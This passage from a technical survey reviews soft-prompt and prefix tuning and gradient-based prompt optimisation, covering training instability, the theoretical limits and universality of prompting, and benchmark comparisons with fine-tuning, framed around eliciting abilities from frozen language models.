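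More training steps can also make a prompt worse. In another run of the mathematics experiment, recovery peaked at 92.6% after 180 updates and ended at 85.7%. Researchers therefore save the prompt at intervals and keep the best version, but they need separate data to choose it. *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation* chose its single-task prompts by their scores on the test benchmarks, so the paper calls those results exploratory. Lester and colleagues chose prompts on the same development data for which they report scores. Both procedures make the scores somewhat higher than they would be on new questions.

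The position of the prompt matters too, because in a left-to-right model the tokens before the prompt can't attend to it. Li and Liang got slightly lower scores when they put the trained vectors after the input instead of before it. But *Your Model Already Knows* got its best results with the prompt between the image and the text, where the prompt can attend to the image and the text can attend to the prompt. Average precision was 10.0 in that position, against 8.4 with the prompt at the start.

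### Unstable training and recent remedies

*A Survey on Prompt Tuning* (2025) lists sensitivity to the learning rate and inconsistent results across starting values among prompt tuning's main problems. Later work confirms this, especially for small models and small datasets. In *Your Model Already Knows*, scores varied by 20 to 28% between runs that differed only in their random seed. Janusko and colleagues measured agreement with human ratings on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Across three seeds, the standard deviation of this score was at most 0.015 for the 9-billion-parameter Qwen but reached 0.09 for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model.

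They also tested untrained random vectors. The model sometimes rated replies better with these vectors than with none, mainly where it had been giving nearly every reply the same score. Trained prompts did better than random vectors in almost all cases, but disturbing the input can by itself raise a very low performance score, so the unprompted model is not a sufficient baseline.

A failed search can be just as misleading. T5 was originally pretrained to fill gaps in text, with special markers around the missing pieces. When Lester and colleagues trained prompts for this version, several mid-sized models scored 0% on many tasks because they copied part of the input or returned nothing instead of producing a permitted answer. Repeated runs gave similar results, so chance was not the cause. Further pretraining on ordinary text, for a tenth as many steps as the original pretraining, made prompt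 tuning reliable. The models had scored zero because of a tendency in their output that the prompt couldn't override, so the scores were little evidence of whether they could do the tasks.

Some recent remedies change the optimisation. In *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation*, replacing the common AdamW optimiser with the newer Muon raised the average score of four combined prompts from 66.6 to 67.7. *Optimizing Soft Prompt Tuning via Structural Evolution* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats the prompt's vectors as points in space. During training on school mathematics problems, the points settled into a simpler and more stable arrangement as accuracy rose. This is weak evidence that the arrangement affects accuracy, since both would change during any successful run. But Huang and colleagues also added a term to the loss that encourages even spacing between the vectors, and they report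 faster training and higher accuracy.

In *All You Need is One*, Liu, Liang and colleagues try to avoid the slow search for the best prompt length by training a single vector per layer and adding to it the average of the model's representations of the current input. On T5-Large this scored 7.5% higher than ordinary prompt tuning. The method is less useful for studying what an input can elicit, because it changes the model's internal state at every layer, and differently for each input.

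### Prompts that a small network produces

Nordby uses another kind of variable prompt, the conditional soft prompt, which acts only at the input. A small network turns a few numbers that describe the desired behaviour into the prompt's vectors. For chess, the numbers are the players' Elo ratings, a standard measure of strength. For finding a path across a grid, they are the numbers of wasted steps and illegal moves that the answer should contain.

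Each prompt vector has its own network. If c is the list of conditions, the network for vector i computes

s_i = B_i · m(A_i · c + a_i) + b_i,

where m is a smooth nonlinear function called Mish and the hidden layer has 128 units. Backpropagation continues through s_i to the matrices A_i and B_i and the offsets a_i and b_i, which are the only numbers that training changes. Afterwards, an evaluator can enter new ratings and get a new prompt without another search.

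With two conditions and d = 4,096, each network has about 529,000 parameters, or 129 times as many as the vector it produces. Li and Liang also use a large network to generate their prefixes, because training the prefixes directly was unstable. Their network always produces the same prefix, so they can discard the network after training, but a conditional prompt needs its network every time the conditions change. Keeping the network creates a risk when measuring ability, because it could work out part of the answer itself if the conditions included the whole question. It has little opportunity to do so when the conditions are only a few ratings or move counts. Nordby notes that an ordinary soft prompt with the conditions written out as text could often do the same job, but doesn't test which works better.

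### What is lost without text

A soft prompt consists of vectors rather than text, so nobody can type it into a chat window or read it to check for leaked answers. The vectors are also fitted to the model that produced the gradients. *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation* must retrain its prompts for each new model, although the prompts in *Your Model Already Knows* gave a small improvement on a newer model without retraining.

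Nordby regards the need for access to the model's internals as a safety advantage. A developer can use soft prompts to look for dangerous abilities without giving the public a text that unlocks them. A high score with a soft prompt shows what the frozen network can do with an input chosen from a much larger space than text. It doesn't show that an ordinary user, who lacks access to the internals, could get the same performance.

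## What theory says a prompt can make a frozen model do

A soft prompt or prefix affects the rest of the input only through attention, so the mathematics of attention limits what it can do. These limits are strict within one layer, looser across a whole network, and almost absent in some specially built networks.

### One prefix vector in one attention head

Each layer of a transformer has several attention heads, which compare queries with keys in the same way but with different weights. Let the score z_ij be the dot product of position i's query and position j's key. The attention weights are the softmax of the scores,

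A_ij = exp(z_ij) / Σ exp(z_ir), with the sum running over all positions r,

and the head outputs t_i = Σ A_ij v_j, where v_j is the value vector at position j.

Petrov, Torr and Bibi, in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (2023), worked out what happens when a prefix adds one vector s at this layer. The queries and keys of the real input tokens stay the same, so their scores do too. The only change is one extra term in the denominator, exp(z_is). Let a be the attention weight that position i now gives to the prefix. The input tokens share the remaining 1 − a in their old proportions:

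A′_ij = (1 − a) A_ij.

The head's new output is therefore

t′_i = a v_s + (1 − a) t_i,

which mixes the prefix's value vector with the original output.

Suppose an attention head gives weights of 0.7 and 0.3 to two tokens with values (1, 0) and (0, 1), so its output is (0.7, 0.3). If a prefix with value (0, 2) takes half the attention, the weights fall to 0.35 and 0.15 and the output becomes (0.35, 1.15), but the ratio between the two tokens' weights is still 7 to 3. In Petrov and colleagues' example, if "tomato" attends most to "salad", no prefix at that layer can change this. Fine-tuning can, because it changes the matrices that produce the queries and keys. *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning* (2021) had already analysed prefixes in a similar way, but didn't examine what they can't do.

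The vector v_s is the same for every input, so the input controls only how far the output moves towards it. A prefix of n vectors offers up to n directions, and the input can change how they are mixed. Trained prefixes may not fully use this freedom. Petrov and colleagues trained a ten-vector prefix for GPT-2 to classify emotions. The first layer divided its attention among the ten vectors in almost the same way for every input, but in the third layer the shares of three vectors varied widely.

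### What changes in later layers

The result assumes that a layer receives the same input vectors with and without a prefix. This holds exactly for the first layer, where the embeddings of the input tokens don't depend on the prompt. Petrov and colleagues confirmed the result for a first-layer attention head of Meta's language model LLaMA. After they rescaled the attention weights on the input tokens to sum to one, the pattern was the same with and without the prefix. But prefixes at lower layers change the queries, keys and values of higher ones, as *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out.

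A simplified network with two attention layers and nothing between them shows how. Write μ for v_s, a_i for the weight that position i gives to the prefix in the first layer, and H for the product of the second layer's query and key matrices. The second layer's score for positions i and j used to be t_i · Ht_j. With a prefix in the first layer it becomes

a_i a_j μ·Hμ + a_j(1 − a_i) t_i·Hμ + a_i(1 − a_j) μ·Ht_j + (1 − a_i)(1 − a_j) t_i·Ht_j.

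The third term can raise the scores of some tokens more than others. If it added 1.5 to the score of the second token in the example above, and the other terms hardly changed, weights of 0.7 and 0.3 would become 0.34 and 0.66. A prefix can therefore reverse an attention pattern one layer later. However, only the last term compares the contents of two input tokens, and the prefix can only rescale that term, whereas fine-tuning can change H itself.

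If soft-prompt vectors come after the input and can attend to it, their values vary with the input from the second layer on. Petrov and colleagues therefore leave open whether such prompts can do more. The same should be true of BERT, where the prompt can attend to the input from any position. The theory therefore only partly covers much of the evidence from BERT, including AutoPrompt's.

*PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) questions how much the limit matters in practice. In its experiments, prefixes significantly changed the attention patterns of large language models, and longer prefixes changed them more, yet performance was still poor. The derivation allows such changes, since a prefix takes attention away from the input in its own layer and can shift the pattern in later layers. Still, the finding suggests that fixed attention patterns may not be the reason a prefix performs badly.

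### Which skills a prefix brought out in small models

Petrov and colleagues trained small transformers on simple tasks with sequences of digits, froze the models, and then trained prefixes for both those tasks and new ones. They counted an answer as correct only if the whole output sequence was right.

| Tasks in pretraining | Layers | Task for the prefix | Accuracy without prefix | Accuracy with prefix |
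|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort ascending | 1 | Sort descending | 0% | 0% |
| Sort ascending, sort descending, add 1, add 2 | 1 | Each of the four | 22–25% | 90–98% |
| The same four | 40 | Sort ascending, then add 1 | 0% | 93% |
| The same four | 40 | Replace each digit by how often it occurs | 0% | 1% |

The model in the first row had learned to attend to the smallest digits first. Sorting in descending order requires attending to the largest first. A one-vector prefix didn't get the model to sort this way, but full fine-tuning did, with 85% accuracy.

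The models in the other rows were trained on four tasks in equal shares, with nothing in the input to indicate which one to do. Without a prefix, their choice of task was more or less random, but a prefix of a single vector was enough to select a task in the one-layer model. Petrov and colleagues suggest that the attention heads work on all four tasks in parallel and that the prefix's bias determines which result the rest of the network uses. In support, they found that the attention layer's outputs formed a separate cluster for each prefix. Without a prefix, these outputs didn't predict which task the model would do.

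The counting task in the last row turns 3, 0, 0, 1 into 1, 2, 2, 1, and a transformer with only two layers and two heads can do it exactly. To test whether the prefix failed just because it had too few trained numbers, Petrov and colleagues compared it with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small correction to some of the weight matrices. In a four-layer model with the same pretraining, LoRA reached 92% on the counting task, while a prefix with exactly as many trained numbers got 0%.

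The size of the prefix therefore doesn't explain the failure, and neither do the fixed attention matrices, which stayed the same in the LoRA run too. LoRA changed only the parts of the network between attention layers, which process each position separately, and that was apparently enough to make the old matrices useful for a new task. A suitable prefix may also exist that training failed to find, as happened with some of the T5 models in Lester and colleagues' experiments. In his thesis, *Universal In-context Approximation*, Petrov (2025) changed the paper's claim that a prefix "cannot" learn a completely new task to "may not".

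### Networks that a prompt can make compute anything

Petrov set out to prove that prompting has a fundamental limit, but ended up proving nearly the opposite. Even the 2023 paper contains a transformer in which one soft-prompt vector can specify any mapping from an input token to an output token. The vector is a lookup table whose i-th number encodes the output token for input token i. A vocabulary of V tokens has V^V such mappings, and a single trigger token could select at most V of them.

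Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024), in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator*, replaced the lookup table with interpolation. They fixed the weights of a single attention head and showed that a suitable prefix can make it approximate any continuous function of one input vector x, if all inputs have the same length. Each prefix vector stores a sample point p_k and the function's value there, f(p_k). The head computes

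f(x) ≈ Σ w_k f(p_k), with w_k proportional to exp(λ x·p_k),

so points near x count most. If x has dot products of 0.9 and 0.1 with two stored points and λ is 5, the nearer point gets 98% of the weight. More points and a larger λ make the approximation as close as desired. For functions of a whole sequence of T tokens, T + 2 attention layers are enough, however precise the result has to be.

This takes a very long prefix. In Petrov's thesis, the upper bound on the prefix length is proportional to ε to the power −(10 + 14m + 4m²), where ε is the allowed error and each input has m + 1 numbers. The proof requires m to be at least 8. At m = 8 the exponent is −378, so halving the error multiplies the bound by about 6 × 10¹¹³. Petrov notes that shorter prefixes might be enough, because the bound may not be tight.

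Several other proofs reach similar conclusions with different networks:

- Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023), in *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning*, showed that some transformer can approximate any function whose output changes at a limited rate, given the right prompt. Petrov objects that this network has to grow deeper as the required precision rises and effectively memorises all the possible functions in advance.
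- *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025) shortens the required prompt considerably with an eight-layer transformer that has an unusual activation function in its first layer.
- *Ask, and it shall be given* proves that there is a single transformer of finite size that can compute every computable function, each with its own prompt.
- Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, found prompts that make one attention layer with random, untrained weights approximate any reasonably smooth function. There is a trade-off between the length of the prompt, the size of its vectors and the width of the network.

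Hsu and Lai's result matters most for elicitation. A random network has no knowledge to elicit, so everything specific to the function must come from the prompt. Getting a network to do a task with some soft prompt therefore doesn't prove that it learned the task in training.

### Why the two sets of results are compatible

The limits concern how input tokens attend to one another, while the universal networks rely on how the input attends to the prompt. In Petrov and colleagues' 2024 construction, the weights make each input token attend only to the prefix and take a weighted average of the values stored there, so the prefix never has to change the relative attention within the input.

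*Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (Meyer, Michelessa et al., 2025) clarifies the difference with a theorem about a single layer and two inputs that end in the same token but differ in the token before it. The output at the last position has to reflect the earlier token, but the prompt contributes in the same direction for both inputs, so for most pairs of desired outputs, no prompt of any length can produce both. A single layer can thus compute almost anything about the token it attends from, but a prompt can't freely change how that token gathers information from others.

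The proofs also differ in which weights they apply to. The universality results show that suitable weights exist, but Petrov considers the weights in his constructions unlikely to arise from ordinary training. Real models also have normalisation layers, which restrict the size of vectors, and compute with limited precision. Petrov suspects that even the best pretrained models are not strictly universal. He hypothesises that prompts in practice change how a model processes individual tokens, while the attention patterns from pretraining move information between them.

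### How many answers a prompt can store

Meyer and colleagues also object that the universality proofs use artificial weights and enormous prompts. They calculate that a construction by Hu and colleagues (2025) would need a prompt longer than 10 to the power 10⁶⁴⁰ to memorise two short input–output pairs. Meyer and colleagues' own main results apply to any transformer, including trained ones.

The argument compares the number of distinguishable behaviours that prompts can produce with the number of possible lists of answers. Suppose that vectors have length at most r and dimension d, that answers must be accurate to within ε, and that changing the prompt by some distance changes the output by at most K times that distance. Very similar prompts then produce nearly the same answers, so n prompt vectors allow at most about (3Kr/ε)^(dn) distinguishable behaviours. If each answer is m vectors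 long, k inputs have at least (r/3ε)^(dmk) distinguishable lists of answers. Once k exceeds a constant times n/m, the lists outnumber the behaviours, and the share of lists that prompts can produce falls exponentially as k grows.

The number of arbitrary answers a prompt can store therefore grows at most in proportion to its length. With invented values of r = 30, ε = 1 and K = 1,000, the limit is about five one-vector answers per prompt vector. K may be far larger in real networks, which would make the limit much less restrictive. Answers from a short list of labels also need less precision than arbitrary vectors, so a prompt could store more of them. A second theorem shows that for any given network, vector size and precision, no prompt, however long, can store more than a fixed number of arbitrary answers.

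### What to expect when measuring ability

Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, treat a pretrained model as a Bayesian predictor that uses its input to infer which task it faces. A model trained equally on four tasks starts by giving each a probability of 25%. If a prompt is 100 times as likely under one task as under each of the others, that task's probability rises to 97%. No prompt can raise the probability of a task that starts at zero. Genewein and colleagues conclude that some limits of prompting can be overcome only by changing the weights.

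This agrees with Petrov and colleagues' experiments. Learned prompts should easily select a skill the model learned in pretraining and should often be able to combine several, but they should have difficulty with skills that require the model to relate input tokens to one another in a new way.

It is harder to say which skills are new to a large model. Petrov's thesis reports that Tanzer and colleagues (2024) gave large commercial models parts of the only grammar book of Kalamang, a language with very few written sources, and the models came close to human performance. This contradicted Petrov and colleagues' earlier prediction that a model would fail to translate into a language it had never seen, even with many translated examples in the prompt. Aycock and colleagues (2025) later found that the gain came mainly from the book's translated examples rather than its explanations of grammar.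 The models apparently already had a general ability to use such examples. By Greenblatt and colleagues' standard, the result doesn't show that the models already knew Kalamang, because the prompt supplied the language.

Petrov and colleagues suggest using prefixes to find out which skills a model has, reasoning that a failed prefix probably means a key skill is missing. But the search may also have missed a prefix that works. A short prefix that works on many new inputs is better evidence that the model already had the skill than a long one, because a short prefix has less room to store a solution.

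## Benchmark comparisons with other ways of adapting a model

The size of the gain from a learned prompt depends on what it is compared with. On SST-2, a standard set of short film reviews, RoBERTa classified 85.2% correctly with the hand-written prompt of Shin and colleagues, 91.4% with trigger tokens, and 96.7% after fine-tuning. The trigger tokens therefore closed just over half the gap between the hand-written prompt and fine-tuning.

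### AutoPrompt and simpler uses of the same labels

The hand-written prompt is a weak baseline, because the person who wrote it used no labelled reviews and the search used many. Shin and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on the average of the vectors that the frozen model computes for a text. Both the classifier and the trigger tokens are fitted to labelled examples without changing the model's weights. The table compares accuracy on film reviews and on a test of inference, where the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The three classes are equally common in this version of the test, so guessing gives 33.3%.

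| Method | Reviews, BERT | Reviews, RoBERTa | Inference, BERT | Inference, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written prompt | 63.2% | 85.2% | – | – |
| Linear classifier | 83.4% | 88.8% | 49.5% | 49.4% |
| Trigger tokens | 82.3% | 91.4% | 55.4% | 69.3% |
| Fine-tuning | 93.5% | 96.7% | 84.0% | – |

On film reviews with BERT, the linear classifier did slightly better than the trigger tokens, so their 19-point gain over the hand-written prompt is little evidence of an advantage specific to prompts. The inference results are more impressive, with RoBERTa scoring 20 points higher with trigger tokens than with the linear classifier on a balanced version of the dataset. On the original version, where 56.7% of the pairs are neutral, the linear classifier did better, reaching 68.0% with BERT and 72.6% with RoBERTa, compared with 62.3% and 65.0% for trigger tokens.

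On the task of choosing only between entailment and contradiction, Shin and colleagues' learned prompts scored 85.7% and 87.3%, while fine-tuned BERT scored 95.6%. Shin and colleagues called the results comparable, but the prompts led to about three times as many errors. On the paraphrase and entailment datasets where the learned prompts scored close to chance, their hand-written prompts did too.

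### Does the gap to fine-tuning close in larger models?

BERT and RoBERTa have at most a few hundred million parameters. Lester and colleagues trained soft prompts for five sizes of T5, the largest with 11 billion parameters, and tested them on SuperGLUE, a collection of eight difficult English comprehension tasks. Fine-tuning was clearly better for the small models, but its lead shrank as the models grew. At the largest size, prompt tuning matched even a T5 model fine-tuned on all eight tasks together, while training over 20,000 times fewer parameters per task.

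The largest model also did well with a single-vector prompt, while most of the smaller ones needed more vectors. Lester and colleagues suggest that a larger model needs less signal to produce the desired behaviour. One would expect this if the prompt mainly selects a skill the model already has.

Lester and colleagues also compared soft prompts with few-shot prompting. A prompt-tuned T5 with fewer than 800 million parameters beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which got its examples as text. The comparison involves different models and very different amounts of data, because the soft prompts were trained on whole training sets. When they gave GPT-3's text prompts to T5, it scored far below GPT-3 models of similar size, so at least part of the soft prompts' advantage came from training rather than a better underlying model.

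The most extensive recent test, *PEFT-Bench* (Belanec, Pecher and colleagues, 2025), produced very different results. It compared seven ways of adapting Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a post-trained model, on 27 datasets. The table shows the averages of the published scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, and the accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. BitFit is a form of fine-tuning that trains only the constants added to the outputs of some layers.

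| Method | Numbers trained | Average score | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 56.6 | 79.2 |
| Prompt tuning | 409,600 | 50.2 | 73.6 |
| Prefix tuning | 34,177,536 | 41.9 | 37.8 |
| BitFit | 163,840 | 74.9 | 68.3 |
| LoRA | 14,680,064 | 77.9 | 69.1 |

Prompt tuning made the model worse on average, while BitFit improved it by 18 points with fewer than half as many trained parameters. Prompt tuning's poor result therefore can't be due to the small size of the soft prompt.

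The training settings probably explain much of it. Belanec and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00005 for every method, while Janusko and colleagues used a rate 600 times higher to train soft prompts for Llama models of similar size. Belanec and colleagues also started each prompt from 100 random vocabulary tokens, and in many cases the trained prompt still looks like a string of random words that training barely changed. Adding the prompt raised the score from 59.2 to 59.9 on a large inference dataset, but lowered it from 62.2 to 23.6 on a test of how everyday situations continue. Belanec and colleagues suggest that soft prompts would need separate tuning for each dataset. Their results show that prompt tuning is unreliable with off-the-shelf settings, but are weak evidence about the best score a soft prompt could reach.

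Another possible explanation is that the prompt can attend to the input that follows it in T5 and BERT, but not in Llama. No experiment here separates the effect of this difference from that of the learning rate.

On GSM8K, all seven methods scored below the unmodified model. Prompt tuning lowered the score by 5.6 points and LoRA by 10.1. Belanec and colleagues found similar drops on most of their programming tasks and suspect that training on example solutions suits short answers better than long chains of reasoning. A trained prompt's low score on such a task is therefore not evidence that the model lacks the ability, since the same model does better without the prompt.

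### PolyPrompt: five vectors per language

*PolyPrompt* (Roll, 2025) used soft prompts to improve a small model's performance in 15 languages. The method trains five vectors for each language. Software identifies a question's language and puts the matching vectors in front of the question. The answer is whichever of the letters A to D the frozen model assigns the highest probability. Roll calls the vectors "trigger tokens", but they are soft prompts because the method never converts them to vocabulary tokens.

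The test was Global MMLU, which has the same 14,042 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects in each language. Roll reports that after one pass through the training data, the post-trained version of Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters improved by 3.7% to 19.9% relative to its starting score. The gains are smaller in percentage points.

| Language | No added prompt | Five trained vectors | Gain in points | Relative gain |
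|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 35.6% | 42.7% | 7.1 | 19.9% |
| French | 36.1% | 42.5% | 6.4 | 17.7% |
| English | 43.9% | 49.5% | 5.6 | 12.8% |
| Swahili | 30.7% | 34.8% | 4.1 | 13.4% |
| Korean | 34.2% | 37.1% | 2.9 | 8.5% |
| Amharic | 26.7% | 27.7% | 1.0 | 3.7% |

The average gain across all 15 languages was 4.3 points, and the base version of the same model gained about as much. In Amharic, the model scored close to the 25% expected from random guessing with or without the vectors, so it could hardly do the task. The Amharic gain is also within the margin of error, about 1.6 points either way for a test of roughly 2,800 questions.

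Roll concludes that the vectors unlock latent multilingual abilities, but the scores only partly support this. English gained more than the other 14 languages did on average, which widened its lead from 10.5 to 11.9 points. Much of the benefit must therefore come from something that isn't specific to other languages, such as adapting to this kind of question. Roll trained the vectors on 80% of the benchmark's test questions in each language, over 11,000 of them, and tested on the held-out 20%. The vectors could still have adapted to the benchmark's style and to how often each letter is correct.

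The model tended to improve least in languages where it started close to chance. This fits the idea that a prompt can only bring out abilities a model already has, but a model also can't learn much from training questions it can't read.

The baselines were also weak. Asking the model to translate each question into English first usually lowered its score. Translating with Google's service led to even lower scores in the two languages that Roll compared, one of which was English. Roll included no few-shot or fine-tuned baseline, although 11,000 labelled questions would be plenty for fine-tuning. Roll also didn't train one set of vectors for all languages, which would have shown whether separate prompts were necessary.

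### Passing gradients through written reasoning

Training a soft prompt for multiple-choice questions can use the probability of the answer directly. This works less well for problems that a model solves by writing out its reasoning, because a prompt that helps it answer immediately may not help it reason. In *GREATER*, Das, Kamoi and colleagues (2024) compute the loss after the model has written out its reasoning. Their method, GReaTer, searches for vocabulary tokens, so its prompts are text.

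For an input x and the current prompt p, the model writes a chain of reasoning r. The method then appends a short phrase e, such as "Therefore, the final answer is", and measures how probable the correct answer y has become:

L = −log P(y | x, p, r, e).

The gradient of L with respect to p shows which prompt tokens would help the model arrive at y given this reasoning. GReaTer improves one position of the prompt at a time, in three steps:

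1. The model suggests candidates. For each of five sample questions, followed by the prompt so far, the method takes the ten most probable next tokens and keeps those that all five questions have in common.
2. The model writes its reasoning for the training examples, and the method computes the loss and its gradient for each candidate.
3. The method tests the three candidates with the most promising gradients and keeps the one with the lowest loss.

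The first step prevents most of the gibberish that AutoPrompt produces, because the search uses the gradient to choose only among plausible continuations. A small penalty for improbable text has the same purpose.

The gradient is still an approximation, as in AutoPrompt, but with an additional source of error. Changing the prompt would also change the reasoning r that the model writes, but the gradient treats r as fixed because it consists of discrete tokens. The gradient therefore captures only how the prompt affects the answer once the reasoning is written. Even so, when Das and colleagues left out the reasoning and computed the loss on an immediate answer, performance dropped markedly on the two tasks they tried.

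GReaTer compares its method with the standard instruction "Let's think step by step" and with four methods in which a language model rewrites the prompt. In the table, the same small model did the rewriting, and each cell shows the best of the four methods. BBH is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, of which GReaTer uses 21, and FOLIO tests formal logic.

| Model | Prompt | GSM8K | BBH | FOLIO |
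|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Think step by step | 79.6 | 62.2 | 58.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | Best rewritten prompt | 81.1 | 63.1 | 62.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | GReaTer | 82.6 | 68.7 | 62.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Think step by step | 88.6 | 71.7 | 65.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Best rewritten prompt | 88.6 | 72.9 | 67.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | GReaTer | 89.4 | 76.6 | 69.1 |

The gains on BBH over the standard instruction are substantial, at 6.5 points for Llama and 4.9 for Gemma. Each task used only 50 training examples, plus 100 more for choosing between prompts. The differences on the other two benchmarks are less certain. FOLIO has 203 test questions, so Llama's four-point gain amounts to eight questions.

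Small models are poor at diagnosing their own mistakes, which puts the rewriting methods at a disadvantage, so Das and colleagues also tested prompts written by larger models such as GPT-4. On five BBH tasks, Llama averaged 71.6 with GReaTer's prompts and 62.8 with the best of the larger models' prompts. On GSM8K, the two kinds of prompt performed almost equally well. But the larger models' prompts came from earlier papers, so they probably weren't tuned for Llama or Gemma, whereas GReaTer's were. The comparison also has no few-shot or fine-tuned baselines.

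*GREATERPROMPT* (Zheng, Das and colleagues, 2025) presents a software toolkit from the same group and again reports a score of 71.6 for GReaTer on five BBH tasks, against 58.2 for TextGrad, a rewriting method. The scores on all five tasks are identical to those in the first paper, so this isn't an independent confirmation.

### Using gradients to decide where to edit

GReaTer changes one token at a time, which makes it hard to replace a whole phrase. In *Two-Stage Prompt Optimization for Few-Shot Relation Extraction*, Chakma, Surdeanu and Blanco (2026) first have a language model rewrite the prompt based on its mistakes, then refine the result with a gradient-based method called GradPO.

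GradPO uses the gradient only to find where the wording matters most. It computes the gradient at every token of the prompt and groups neighbouring tokens with large gradients into spans. The model being tested then proposes replacements for each span. The search combines the replacements, keeps the few versions with the lowest loss after each span, and picks the best one on separate data. The resulting prompt is ordinary English apart from an occasional slip such as "query inquery sentence".

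Chakma and colleagues applied this to identifying how two people, places or organisations in a sentence are related. The model is given one example of each of five possible relations and must decide whether a new sentence expresses one of them. Most of the new sentences express none. They measured performance with F1, which combines the share of reported relations that are correct with the share of real relations that the model finds. These are the results for Qwen3-4B on one of their two datasets.

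| Second stage | After 5 rounds of rewriting | After 10 rounds of rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.5 | 28.3 |
| GReaTer | 25.9 | 28.8 |
| GradPO | 29.0 | 28.9 |
| LPO, without gradients | 24.8 | 31.9 |

The highest score in Chakma and colleagues' results is 31.9, compared with 24.0 for the original prompt. It came from LPO, which asks a language model to find and rewrite the weak passages. They nonetheless present the 29.0 from GradPO, which uses gradients, as a new record, up from 27.6. GradPO was more consistent, improving 14 of 19 prompts across two models, two datasets and three rewriting methods, while LPO and GReaTer improved 8 each.

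### Training the vectors of a written instruction

Another method, *EmbedGrad* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), starts with the embeddings of a complete instruction written by a person, such as "please reason step by step", and adjusts them by gradient descent. The result is a soft prompt rather than text.

Their most striking result is on Math500, a set of competition problems. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 14.74% with the original instruction and 58.96% with the adjusted vectors. Before the adjustment, though, the model often repeated its last phrase until it ran out of space. Hou and colleagues found such loops in over two-thirds of its failed solutions, or more than half of all the problems. The loops almost disappeared after the adjustment, so stopping them could account for the whole 44-point gain. The 7-billion-parameter version started at 56.18% and gained only 9.16 points.

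Other baselines look similarly low. The smallest model correctly classified 20.24% of film reviews as positive or negative. Guessing would give about 50%, so the model must often have failed to give a usable answer. Fixing such failures is a form of elicitation, but a better instruction or a different way of reading the answer might fix them too. Hou and colleagues report only scores before and after their adjustment, and do not compare it with a few-shot prompt, an ordinary soft prompt or fine-tuning.

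Some of the test sets were also very small. The percentages for causal judgement are consistent with a test set of 95 questions, in which case the 14-billion-parameter model would have improved from 69.47% to 71.58% by answering two more questions correctly.

### Why "textual gradients" are not gradients

The rewriting methods borrow the vocabulary of gradient descent. Pryzant and colleagues introduced the term "textual gradient" in 2023 for written feedback on a prompt, and TextGrad extended the idea to whole systems of language models. Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, set out the analogy as three requests to a language model:

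| Request to the language model | Supposed equivalent |
|---|---|
| How should the answer change to get a better evaluation? | Gradient of the loss with respect to the answer |
| How should the prompt change to improve the answer in that way? | Gradient with respect to the prompt, by the chain rule |
| Rewrite the prompt using this advice. | A step of gradient descent |

A small enough step against a real gradient lowers the loss on the examples used, unless the gradient is zero. Written advice has no step size and offers no such guarantee. It also depends on what the advising model has learned about the task, whereas a gradient depends only on the tested model, the prompt and the examples.

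The analogy could still accurately describe how the methods behave. Melcer and colleagues tested this on graduate-level science questions, puzzles about who is lying, and arithmetic with invented operations. Claude 3.7 Sonnet both wrote and followed the prompts, and the researchers optimized each prompt on 30 training questions.

If the feedback worked like a gradient, wrong answers in the training data should hurt performance. Melcer and colleagues replaced all the correct answers with wrong ones and found no significant drop on any of the three datasets. Removing the answers significantly hurt performance only on the liar puzzles. They also ran 100 steps of optimisation on the same 30 questions. Gradient descent should overfit such a small set and keep raising the training scores, but the scores were about the same after ten passes as after one. The model didn't learn the wrong answers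 when it trained on them either. Combining the three requests into one made a significant difference only on the liar puzzles, where it lowered performance.

Most of these tests used 30 runs per condition, enough to detect a large effect about 79% of the time. The versions that checked each new prompt on separate data had only five runs and little chance of detecting any effect. The tests could therefore have missed a modest harm from wrong labels, but wrong labels should have done more than modest harm to a method that truly followed them.

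Melcer and colleagues think the rewritten prompts mostly contain general advice, such as to reason step by step or to keep answers short enough to finish. One of the best prompts for the liar puzzles included an instruction never to accept "unknown" as an answer. Some of the puzzles can't be solved, so the instruction was wrong, but it raised the score because the model had been answering "unknown" too often. The instruction came from a mistake by the language model that evaluated the answers.

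These results count against the metaphor, but they make rewriting attractive for elicitation. If a prompt works as well with wrong training labels as with right ones, its benefit can't come from correct answers that leaked into it. This argument is weaker when a stronger model does the rewriting, because that model can share its own knowledge through the prompt, as Das and colleagues point out.

### When each approach does best

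Larger models make learned prompts more competitive with fine-tuning but reduce their advantage over a written instruction. Lester and colleagues observed the first effect in T5. Hou and colleagues observed the second when they tested models on recognising eight emotions in Chinese text. The adjusted vectors added 74.5 points for a model with half a billion parameters and 8.2 for one with 14 billion. Das and colleagues likewise saw smaller gains for stronger models. Both effects make sense if larger models already have more of the necessary skills and follow plain instructions better, since a learned prompt would then need to add fewer skills and a written instruction would already draw out more of the model's ability.

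Fine-tuning is the safest choice for a high score on tasks with short answers if you have plenty of labelled data and access to the weights. LoRA beat prompt tuning on 24 of the 27 datasets in Belanec and colleagues' comparison, and it needed no special settings. A soft prompt can score nearly as well as fine-tuning in a large model, but only with careful training, so its main practical advantage is that a single frozen model can serve many tasks.

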